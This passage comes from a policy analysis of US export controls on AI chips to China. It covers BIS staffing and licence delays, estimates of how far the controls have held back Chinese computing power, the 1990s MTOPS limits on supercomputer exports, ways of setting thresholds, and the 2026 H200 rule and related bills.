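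On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites or apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. If BIS can control renting a chip, China's wish to control where its companies run their models is unsurprising. But the draft would also help Beijing keep valuable technology at home, which it might want regardless of US controls, and the ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

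China has retaliated against narrow measures as well as broad ones. It banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the day after BIS announced the controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and those controls had a fairly precise target. So a shorter list would not guarantee that China won't retaliate, but a government can avoid provoking retaliation over items it does not much care about. The ownership rule set off a crisis over magnets, and the United States then suspended it.

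Pressure on partners has also produced some results. BIS says its trade agreements with several countries require them to align with American export controls and cooperate on enforcement. Detailed cooperation will be difficult for now, because TTNews found that the BIS office created to work with allies on export controls had no staff.

### The people who run the list

The number of BIS staff who write rules and review licences barely changed between 2013 and 2024. *Export Controls* (2025), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that BIS's budget roughly doubled in that time, while the Export Administration, which does this work, went from 217 positions to 218. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, and most of the other new positions went to an office that screens technology used inside the United States. Over the same period, BIS took on firearms licensing, the sanctions on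 Russia and the chip controls.

BIS's head count fell by 101, or 19 per cent, between 2024 and April 2026, according to TTNews. At least 15 licensing officers had left, as had the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in the Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025.

BIS has received more money, mainly for enforcement. It asked Congress for an extra $132 million for 2026 to hire almost 200 enforcement agents and 18 officers to monitor compliance abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Its budget of about $190 million rose by 23 per cent, roughly a third of the increase it had requested. GAO had recommended a long-term plan for how many people BIS needs. The Commerce Department agreed, then told the auditors in December 2025 that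 it would not respond further, according to GAO's page for the report.

BIS processed nearly 38,000 licence applications in the 2023 financial year and about 30,500 in 2025. The average time rose from 38 days to 62. BIS points out that 62 days is close to the 2024 average of 60 and within the legal limit of 90, and that a government shutdown cost it 43 days. Exporters report much longer waits:

| Source | What it covers | Waiting time |
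| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS | All applications processed in 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, reported by TTNews | Members' chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan, first half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| CSIS | 31 exporters, early 2026 | More than 180 days on average for 56% of them |

These figures can all be accurate. An average of processed applications leaves out those still waiting. If officials clear 90 easy cases in 30 days each and leave ten hard ones pending for a year, the published average is 30 days until they decide the hard ones. In CSIS's survey, companies that sell mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, and the others reported 135. Several believed that BIS was holding Chinese applications at the last stage until its leaders settled a policy. A US official quoted by Marine Link in 2025 called the backlog the longest in more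 than three decades.

Much of this has nothing to do with the length of the list. TTNews quotes a person familiar with the agency as saying that applications fell by 15 per cent between 2024 and 2025, so BIS slowed down while it had less to process. Several people told TTNews that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. At 30,500 a year, that is about 120 each working day, which would take eight hours at four minutes each. The person familiar with the agency denies that closer control by its leaders caused a backlog.

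Still, the existing staff have to administer a broad list. If a new rule adds 5,000 applications a year but no staff, officials have 14 per cent less time for each application, including the few that matter most, unless they can quickly identify those few. The new applications may also take longer to process. The November 2026 rule on rented computing, for example, provides for case-by-case review, which takes longer than refusing an application under a presumption of denial.

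Physical checks are even scarcer. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in the 2025 financial year, an average of 25 in each of 73 countries, and these covered every kind of product it controls, from firearms to machine tools. A wider licence requirement for chips in Malaysia adds to the shipments that should be checked.

BIS has also made less use of its narrowest tool, the Entity List, which names particular companies. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that BIS had made no additions to the list since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023, and had reportedly declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and a critic of the administration, and the truce with China probably explains the halt at least as well as a lack of staff. But a government that stops naming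 particular companies has to rely more on rules that cover everyone.

### Lawful sales that firms refuse

Controls also prevent some legal trade. Crosignani and colleagues found that after BIS listed a Chinese customer, American suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers and took on fewer new ones. The researchers think the suppliers feared being held liable if an unlisted customer passed their goods to a listed one.

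Refusing a sale can be sensible even when it is probably legal. Suppose a $100,000 sale would bring a profit of $10,000. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty for an export violation was $374,474 or twice the value of the sale, whichever was higher. If the seller thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that the sale is a violation, and expects the maximum penalty if it is, the expected penalty is about $11,200, which is more than the profit. Once legal fees and bad publicity are included, an even smaller chance would outweigh the profit. A large company can pay lawyers to reduce the doubt to 1 per cent, but their work would cost more than a single small order is worth.

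Broad rules increase uncertainty because more of them depend on facts the seller cannot see, such as a buyer's ultimate parent or a data centre's tenants. Clear advice would reduce that uncertainty, but exporters say they get less of it than they used to. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a US-China Business Council survey with only 20 respondents, found that 45 per cent complained about limited contact with the Commerce Department, including the postponement of BIS's annual conference. Only 8 per cent of respondents to the CSIS survey called BIS "very responsive", although BIS says it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in the 2025 financial year, nearly 5,000 more than the year before.

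Penalties have risen at the same time, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes the combination of more enforcement and less engagement with industry as a growing compliance burden. Some of the caution among suppliers is defensible, because smugglers use unlisted firms as fronts, and a supplier who refuses a doubtful order may prevent a diversion that officials would have missed. But nobody records refused sales, so BIS cannot tell how many would have been dangerous.

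### What the controls have achieved

The main benefit supporters claim is a large gap in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which puts China's total at about 2 million. It also estimates the world's stock at more than 15 million, so China had around 13 per cent. Epoch AI researchers had reached a similar figure in early 2025 by cataloguing large AI clusters, finding about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Their catalogue covered only a fraction of all clusters, and Chinese companies are secretive about theirs, so the agreement may be partly luck.

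China's share would probably have been higher without the controls. Smugglers would have had no reason to move hundreds of thousands of chips if they were freely available. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. China's equipment programme has not yet produced a replacement for the machines that ASML cannot sell it.

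It is hard to estimate how much higher, because American companies also spend far more. Microsoft planned to invest about $80 billion in AI data centres in its 2025 financial year alone, while Alibaba announced about $53 billion over three years. Some of the gap would exist even if every chip were for sale. By late 2026, Beijing's choices also accounted for some of it. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong have nearly a third as much computing power as all the AI chips China had at the end of 2025, and almost as much as those smugglers had brought in by then.

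The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips, and the controls have not kept Chinese models years behind. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average. Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips with efficient methods, and they can learn from what American companies release. A shortage of computing power may matter more for other things, such as running many experiments at once or serving hundreds of millions of users, and a seven-month lead could be valuable if AI is improving quickly.

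Even less is known about whether the controls have achieved their original aim of restraining China's military. The military's needs are modest, and a country with 2 million chips can meet them first. No public estimate shows that the controls have delayed a particular Chinese weapon.

The estimates also do not separate the effects of individual provisions. The restrictions on the best data-centre chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines probably account for most of whatever the controls have added to the gap, because China cannot yet make these in quantity. The limit that covers the fastest gaming cards is unlikely to have added much, since Nvidia kept selling slower versions in China.

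## How limits on computer exports were set in the 1990s

Other ordinary products crossed an American performance limit before gaming cards did. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers, which other countries could use to design weapons, break codes and detect submarines. The limit was a single number, which the government raised almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002 as business machines and then desktops kept reaching it. The government also paid for a study of where to set the limit, so the choice is well documented.

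### A single number for a computer's speed

From 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled the ten or so fastest models by name. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to think that licensing decisions were arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the names with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For one processor, the calculation was:

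MTOPS = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

Word length means the same as bit length in total processing performance (TPP), today's measure for AI chips. The 1990s formula counted a 32-bit operation as two-thirds of a 64-bit one, whereas TPP counts it as half. If a computer had several processors, the exporter added up their scores, with a reduction for the work lost in coordinating them. The formula gave no score to a network of separate computers.

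Like TPP, MTOPS depended only on hardware, so an exporter could calculate it without running any software, but it had some of the same faults. In a NASA test, more than half of a set of standard programs were too big for any of the workstations tested, which could not have been predicted from MTOPS scores. The measure also left out how fast a computer exchanged data with external devices, and accounted only indirectly for the links between processors.

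Fixed limits also went out of date quickly. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested tying them to the performance of current machines. In early 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made powerful desktop computers for engineers and film studios, urged President Clinton to lift the controls because the company's workstations exceeded the supercomputer limit. The government raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS a year later.

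### The lower bound: what nobody can control

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study to find a better-founded limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) started from three conditions. Some important military task must need a fast computer, some country of concern must be able to carry out that task, and governments must be able to control the computer. The first two conditions are necessary for the control to have a purpose, and the third is necessary for it to work.

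The researchers turned these conditions into a range. Its lower bound was the performance of the fastest computers that governments could not realistically control. They judged controllability by a machine's size, price and age, the number sold, whether dealers sold it, and how easily an owner could add processors. If a country of concern had built a faster machine, that machine's performance would have been the lower bound, but by 1995 Russian, Chinese and Indian computers had fallen behind the uncontrollable Western ones.

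The Silicon Graphics Challenge, a computer for offices and laboratories, shows how these factors worked together. It could hold up to 36 processors, but a buyer could start with a small version that was below the limit and cost a few hundred thousand dollars or less. The owner could upgrade it by switching it off, inserting more processor boards and switching it on again. The company had sold several thousand, many through dealers, and thought it still knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each one now contained.

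Goodman and colleagues assumed that a machine like this became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when owners began to sell used ones. The lower bound was fairly easy to forecast because the machines that would set it in 1997 were already on sale in 1995. The group put the bound at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

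The researchers mostly left linked computers out when they calculated the bound, although they accepted that nobody could control them. An ordinary office network was too slow for many tasks. In one weather-forecasting test, a group of linked workstations ran four times slower than a single-processor Cray supercomputer, and adding machines beyond the eighth helped little. Setting the bound by such a group's combined score would have lifted controls on single computers that were much more useful than the group.

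### The upper bound: what military tasks need

For the upper bound, the researchers asked engineers and military users for the least powerful computer that would be useful for each task. The answer often depended on how soon they needed results, since a code-breaker who needs the key within 24 hours gains little from a computer that takes a month. The minimum could also be far below the power of the computers people used. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS Cray, so by 1995 no workable control could have kept another country from getting enough computing power to design a similar plane.

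The upper bound was the performance needed for the least demanding important task that still required a computer whose export could be controlled. In 1995 this was about 7,000 MTOPS, the starting point for a group of tasks that included processing sonar and radar signals. Another group, which included military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000 MTOPS.

A limit made sense only between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. A lower one would have burdened sellers without stopping anyone, and a higher one would have allowed the export of computers that an adversary needed and could not easily get elsewhere. The researchers saw a good case for a limit near 7,000, because very few additional tasks became possible between 4,000 and 7,000, and the higher figure would stay workable until the end of 1996, while 5,000 would soon be obsolete. Ideally, they wrote, a limit should be above the level at which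 many computers sell and below the level at which many military tasks begin, though there might be no such limit.

The range also moves, so Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to recalculate both bounds at least once a year. Once the lower bound passed 7,000, controls could no longer protect the sonar and radar tasks, and officials would have to settle for protecting those at 10,000. The policy fails altogether once the lower bound passes every task that matters. By 1995, the two tasks that had traditionally justified the controls, designing a basic nuclear weapon and breaking codes, already no longer required a controllable computer. About two-thirds of the weapons research programmes in the study could run adequately on linked ordinary machines.

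Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had plenty of military uses, but it was getting hard to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that controls could still severely delay.

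### Four tiers and a rising limit

President Clinton announced new limits in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. The rule sorted countries into four tiers by their relations with the United States, their record on weapons proliferation and the risk of diversion. Tier 1, mainly western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 included South Korea, South America and much of South-east Asia. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, where military buyers needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers for those above 7,000. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost no computers.

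Most of the later limits in the table come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), and the tasks come from their summary of the two studies. Each task first fell below the tier 3 limit at the date shown. The tier 2 figures for 2000 come from the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military task now below the tier 3 limit |
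| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | Strike aircraft design (4,000 to 6,000) |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | Sea-floor modelling for submarine design (8,000 to 9,000) |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | Modelling turbulence around aircraft (15,500 to 17,500) |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | Weather forecasting (20,000 to 22,000) |
| January 2001 | Merged with tier 1 | 85,000 | Three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons (46,000 to 76,000) |
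| January 2002 | Merged with tier 1 | 190,000 | Sonar processing for several towed arrays (from 120,000) |

The first tier 3 limit, 7,000, was at the top of the range that Goodman and colleagues had recommended. It stayed there for more than three years, although they had forecast that the lower bound would pass it in 1997. After 1999 the limit rose about fifteenfold in two and a half years, and by 2002 it was above the starting level of every task on the list. Officials had raised the limit to follow the lower bound, at first late and then quickly, and had stopped using the upper bound.

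Congress was partly responsible for the delays. After several unlicensed sales, including 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, it added export requirements to the defence authorization act for the 1998 financial year. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to inspect every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the 2,000 level only by sending Congress a written justification and then waiting six months.

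The six-month wait was long for this market. In July 1999 the administration announced that the notice level would rise to 6,500, and on the day the wait ended it announced a further rise to 12,500. The second rise took effect on 14 August 2000, and more changes followed on 30 August. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

During one of these waits, some personal computers became fast enough to be legally classed as supercomputers. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop launched in August 1999, exceeded the 2,000 level, and Apple advertised it surrounded by tanks. By 2004 most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so under the 1996 rule many would have needed a licence for sale to a civilian buyer in China. Inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits in January 2002, including some to computers that were no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

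The government reportedly set the 2002 limit of 190,000 in response to a single product, Intel's Itanium processor. A popular type of server with 32 Itaniums scored 190,000, and the government expected such machines to sell in large numbers, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. A year later the government removed most controls on general-purpose processors, which made them easier to export than the computers built from them. It kept the controls for military users in countries such as China and Russia.

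### What GAO criticised

GAO, Congress's audit office, criticised the government's reasoning after nearly every change. In September 1998 GAO reported that Goodman and colleagues had given no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Their test was vague at important points. For example, they put the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand, and did not estimate what tracking would cost.

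GAO also found that foreign companies were not an easy alternative source, because subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. This is a fair objection to the claim that China could simply have bought elsewhere. It only partly addresses the study's argument, which was mainly about American machines that owners might upgrade or resell. But GAO also asked government agencies for cases of buyers in countries of concern secretly upgrading American computers beyond the limit, and they provided none.

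The more serious gap concerned security. The study was supposed to assess how countries of concern would use fast computers, but it covered only American uses. Its main author said the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment either. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000, well below the level the study called uncontrollable. A low limit can be defended as a way to make sellers refuse known military buyers, but nobody seems to have written that argument down.

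In June 1998 the Energy Department studied one use, nuclear weapons development, and found that a computer's value depended heavily on who had it. Fast computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests in May 1998, because the tests had given them real data for their simulations. An upper bound based on American practice therefore can't be right for every country.

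In December 2000 GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones. Three months later, GAO told Congress that the president's report on the January 2001 increase in the limit recognised the trend towards linking machines, but did not cover all the significant military uses at the new level or their effect on security. It objected to the 2002 increase on similar grounds. If linking machines had already defeated the control, more analysis of military needs could not have saved the limit, but the government could have learned from it which tasks it could no longer prevent and which still justified other measures.

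### A new measure in 2006

By 2001 GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a commission at CSIS had all recommended dropping MTOPS, but they disagreed about what should replace it. According to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001), the Pentagon board found that buyers could easily get round the controls by late 1999, and wanted the government to protect its specialised military software instead. The CSIS commission thought no measure of a system's performance was adequate, and that the controls should end. Another idea was to restrict the equipment that links computers, but much of it was cheap and available from other countries.

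The government kept a numerical limit and changed the measure. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted adjusted peak performance:

Adjusted peak performance = trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weight

The operations are additions and multiplications in floating point, the format that scientific simulations use. Vector processors, which traditional supercomputers used to apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, had a weight of 0.9. All other processors had a weight of 0.3, so a computer built from them scored a third as much as a vector machine with the same peak speed. The United States adopted the measure in 2006 with a limit of 0.75, which ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations a second. The limit exempted most business machines but did not address separate computers that a buyer linked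 after delivery. According to LegiStorm, GAO reported in June 2006 that the president's justification did not fully meet the requirements of the 1998 act.

By contrast, recent AI chips usually get their TPP score from 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is generally too imprecise for simulating explosions.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

The lower bound rises for AI chips for much the same reasons as it did for computers. Performance gets cheaper, ordinary products exceed fixed limits, and buyers can link weaker machines, as they now do with gaming cards. Linking matters even more today because every large AI model trains on thousands of linked chips, whereas many tasks in the 1990s ran better on one large computer than on a group of small ones.

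The largest AI clusters have different building blocks, however. Supercomputer makers in the 1990s were switching to processors designed for workstations, because only a mass market could repay the billions of dollars that a new processor cost. A foreign engineer could get the same processor in a cheap machine from any of several companies. The largest AI clusters use specialised data-centre chips from a few designers, and even fewer factories can make them. Governments can therefore control the chips themselves, whereas officials gave up trying to control individual processors in 2003. But the number of units is a much bigger problem now. Goodman and colleagues thought that several thousand machines might be too many to track, and smugglers alone have moved an estimated 466,000 AI chips into China.

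Demand has changed too. In 1995 nobody had bought the largest possible versions of some supercomputers, because customers did not think they were worth the money. Goodman and colleagues warned that controls on the fastest machines would achieve little if people doing military work chose cheaper ones. The leading AI companies now buy the largest clusters they can, so limiting a rival to small clusters denies it something it wants. The commercial cost of controls is also higher. China bought about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components in 2004, but accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the chip controls.

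The biggest difference between the 1990s limits on computers and limits on AI chips is in the upper bound. The computing needed for a given sonar or aircraft-design task never increased, and better methods gradually reduced it, so a rising lower bound was certain to reach it. Developers of frontier AI models, by contrast, have used more computing for each generation. The upper bound therefore rises too for a control meant to keep a rival behind the frontier, and it may stay above the lower one. But it does not rise for a control meant to deny a fixed capability, such as simulating a warhead, so a limit on AI chips set for that purpose will eventually fail as the limits on computers did.

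## Ways of choosing a limit

Researchers who advised on computer exports in the 1990s looked for a limit above the machines that nobody could control but below those important enough to restrict. A regulator of AI chips could use the same method or one of several others. It could keep a fixed number, as BIS has done with its limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP), or tie the limit to the best chip on the market or the best chip that China can make in quantity. It could also name individual products, or cap the total amount of computing that buyers receive and let them choose the chips.

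### Five rules applied to seven chips

The table shows which of seven chips would be on the list for China under every rule except the cap. The 4,800 limit is real, and the other settings are illustrative:

- The distance rule covers any chip with at least a third of the best chip's TPP. If the B300 is the best, the limit is about 18,700.
- The rival rule covers any chip with a higher TPP than Huawei's 910C, which scores about 12,500.
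- The band rule uses memory speed. The lower bound is the fastest gaming card, at about 1,800 gigabytes a second. The upper bound is an assumed 3,000, the least that is useful for running large models on a big scale. The limit is 2,500.
- The named list dates from the start of 2025 and contains the H20, the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Fixed number | Distance | Rival | Band | Named list |
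| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4 | 1,940 | 300 | No | No | No | No | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xeon 6980P | 6,700 | 845 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

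The MI325X is the only chip on all five lists. The L4 is on none of them, although BIS requires a full licence for it today because of its performance density.

An exporter can usually apply a fixed limit using only a chip's datasheet. But a designer can aim just below the limit, and it becomes stricter every year as chips improve, even if no one decides to tighten it. In October 2022 the limit of 4,800 was 30 per cent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). It is now 9 per cent of the B300's, and a server processor and a gaming card have exceeded it.

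The distance rule fixes that problem by letting the limit rise. If Nvidia's data-centre chips keep improving at their recent rate, a limit of one third would keep buyers about 2.3 years behind, and the B300 would come off the list in early 2029. The rule suits a government that wants to preserve a lead, but not one that wants to deny buyers a fixed capability, because the limit would eventually rise past it.

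The regulator also has to decide what the best chip's score is, and the chip's maker has some influence over that. The B300's 16-bit score is only about 36,000, so a limit set at a third of it would be about 12,000, which would put the H200 back on the list. A company that wanted looser limits would have a reason to advertise the highest score it could.

The rival rule sensibly considers whether the buyer could get the same thing at home. To apply it, officials would need to know what Chinese factories can make, how many of those chips work and how many China needs, and most of that is secret. Both sides can also distort the evidence. An American seller gains by exaggerating Huawei's progress, and Beijing can show off a chip or hide one depending on whether it wants American imports.

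A larger difficulty is that while Huawei cannot meet demand, every imported chip adds to China's total computing power, even if it only matches Huawei's own. The rule therefore works properly only once Chinese factories can meet demand. Whether two chips count as equal also depends on the measure used, since Nvidia's H20 has a fifth of the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's 910C but faster memory.

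A band needs more evidence than any of the other rules, because officials have to study both what they can control and what the forbidden uses require. Gaming cards and the H20 currently differ enough in memory speed for a limit to fit between them, but that gap may not last. Nvidia's top gaming card went from 1,008 to 1,792 gigabytes a second in one generation. The same proportional increase would take the next one to about 3,190, which is above the assumed upper bound. A limit on memory speed alone would then no longer work, and officials would have to consider what a product is for.

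A list of named chips is the easiest limit to read and never covers a gaming card by accident, but it omits chips released after it was written. In the last row of the table, a list drawn up in early 2025 misses the strongest chip because Nvidia had not yet released it. A maker can also avoid the list by changing a chip and giving it a new name. Governments usually respond by adding words such as "or equivalent", but deciding which chips are equivalent again requires a measure.

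### Capping quantity

All five rules sort chips by quality, but a buyer can make up for lower quality by buying more chips. A cap on total computing power addresses this directly. BIS has set such caps for whole countries in the AI Diffusion Rule and has capped rented computing at 12,000,000 TPP.

The unit used to set a limit affects which chips companies buy. If China could import 1 billion TPP a year, its companies could buy about 17,900 B300s, 63,200 H200s or 422,000 H20s. The H20s would have nearly twelve times the total memory bandwidth of the B300s, so companies that mainly wanted to run models would use the whole allowance on H20s, if they could afford the power and buildings. A second cap on total memory bandwidth would prevent this.

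A cap also requires someone to add up competing companies' sales and divide the allowance among them. The count misses smuggled chips unless the government subtracts an estimate of them from the allowance, and estimates for China vary too widely to show how much to subtract. A fixed cap becomes stricter as the world's stock of chips grows. A cap set as a share of American purchases keeps pace, but it makes the amount China may buy depend on how much Americans buy, which has no direct connection with what China could do with the chips.

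Caps are of little use against small military users. An army that needs 500 chips can take them from almost any allowance.

### When to stop extending the list

Whichever rule a government follows, it has to decide how far down the range to go. A simple test is to look at each addition by itself and compare what it denies with what it costs:

Useful computing denied = sales stopped × usefulness for the purpose × (1 − share replaced − share evading)

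The share replaced is the portion buyers make up with domestic or other foreign chips, and the share evading is the portion they smuggle or rent. The cost includes lost profits, licensing work, enforcement and damage to relations with partners.

Every figure in this example is illustrative. Quantities are in H100-equivalents a year.

| Added to the list | Sales stopped | Usefulness | Replaced | Evading | Useful computing denied | Added cost | Cost per H100-equivalent denied |
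| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best data-centre chips | 1,000,000 | 100% | 10% | 25% | 650,000 | $3.25 billion | $5,000 |
| Chips for running models | 200,000 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 80,000 | $1.2 billion | $15,000 |
| Small data-centre cards | 50,000 | 50% | 60% | 20% | 5,000 | $250 million | $50,000 |
| Gaming cards | 300,000 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 6,000 | $900 million | $150,000 |

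The test gives a price for each step but doesn't estimate what denying one H100 is worth, because nobody can say. The government has to decide how much it is willing to pay. If that is $20,000 per H100, it should stop after the step in the second row.

The average for the whole list hides the high cost of the last steps. All four steps together cost $5.6 billion and deny 741,000 H100-equivalents, or about $7,600 each, well under the government's price. But the last two steps cost $1.15 billion and deny only 11,000, at more than $100,000 each. Officials who defend a long list by its total effect are mostly describing the effect of its first few entries.

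The same arithmetic applies to measures against evasion. If a location check cut evasion in the first row from 25 to 20 per cent, it would deny another 50,000 H100-equivalents. If the check cost $500 million, that would be $10,000 per H100-equivalent, which is better value than extending the controls to chips for running models.

The weak point is the data, because no public study has measured what share of AI chips buyers could replace. If that share were 60 per cent in the second row instead of 40, the price would rise from $15,000 to $25,000 and the decision would change. The figures also affect one another, because a ban on one chip raises demand for the next best and for smuggled ones, as happened after the H20 restriction. The share replaced also grows over time if a ban helps Chinese makers improve. A government should therefore repeat the calculation after each change, and treat a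 narrow pass as a reason to wait.

### The January 2026 rule for the H200

The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200 and the MI325X to China. The theory behind this, as the White House adviser David Sacks set it out, is that the United States keeps some leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, while a ban gives the market to Huawei (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). The US Treasury would also collect a 25 per cent tariff on the chips.

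The rule BIS published in January has two ceilings for case-by-case review, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The table compares them with real products to show where they came from. It also includes a chip with half a B300's performance, because Nvidia was reportedly planning one for China in 2025.

| Chip | TPP | Compared with 21,000 | Memory speed (GB/s) | Compared with 6,500 | Below both |
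| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | 15,832 | 25% below | 4,800 | 26% below | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 0.4% below | 6,000 | 8% below | Yes |
| Half a B300 | 28,000 | 33% above | 4,000 | 38% below | No |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 29,360 | 40% above | 3,700 | 43% below | No |
| B300 | 56,000 | 167% above | 8,000 | 23% above | No |

BIS evidently based the TPP ceiling on the MI325X, much as it based the 2022 limit on the A100. AMD has almost no room left, but Nvidia could make a chip 30 per cent faster than the H200, with 30 per cent faster memory, and stay below both ceilings.

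The Gaudi 3 result looks like an accident. Intel advertised the same speed for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so the 16-bit figure gives the chip a very high TPP, although its memory is slower than the H200's. The memory ceiling doesn't change the result for any chip in the table, because the B300 is also over the TPP ceiling. It would matter for a future chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory, the kind the original 3A090 formula missed.

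The rule also caps shipments of each chip to China at 50 per cent of its sales in the United States. This addresses the old problem of chips designed only for China that fall just below the ceilings. Nvidia could not export such a chip without American sales, and would have to sell two in the United States for every one it shipped to China. It could try to do that with discounts, but it would be giving up revenue on two chips to gain a sale of one.

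The cap is a loose limit on China's total AI computing power. Khawam puts it at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. That production estimate fits Huawei's reported plan for 600,000 910Cs, which have about as much TPP as 474,000 H200s. The cap also equals nearly half of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. Beijing has imposed a tighter limit by holding back imports, so the cap has not yet had a real test.

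The remaining safeguards depend on what the exporter certifies, including that its Chinese customer screens its own customers well enough to keep the chips from the military. Khawam cites researchers at CNAS who doubt that anyone can verify this once the chips are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be "permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security" at once, and he wants to prohibit all such sales. His claim is too broad, because a small enough quantity would do little harm whoever received it. But it is a fair criticism of a rule that would allow 900,000 chips and relies on certificates to control who uses them.

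### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI OVERWATCH Act

The GAIN AI Act, one of two other designs that members of Congress have tried, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The limit would have depended on the backlog of American orders, so nobody would have needed to update a numerical threshold. But it would have restrained exports only during a shortage, and officials would have had to tell real orders from speculative ones. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

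Part of the idea survived in the January rule. The idea's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says in a statement reprinted in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) that the rule incorporated its core principles.

The AI OVERWATCH Act sorts chips into two tiers. The details below are from the amendment to the House defence bill that Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered in June 2026.

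| | Covered chips | Restricted chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing entries | Anything in 3A090, 4A090 or related entries, or substantially similar | None |
| Performance | TPP of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | TPP of 21,000; or 1,600 with a density of 21 |
| Bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,400 for memory, 1,100 for links or 1,700 for both together | None |
| New products | No special rule | Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches the covered tier's performance limits |
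| Treatment | Individual licence, after notice and certifications to Congress | BIS must refuse |
| Examples | H20, H200, MI325X | B300 |

The three bandwidth limits are the ones BIS sent to chipmakers by letter in April 2025 but never added to 3A090. If Congress enacted them, exporters could read them in a public text.

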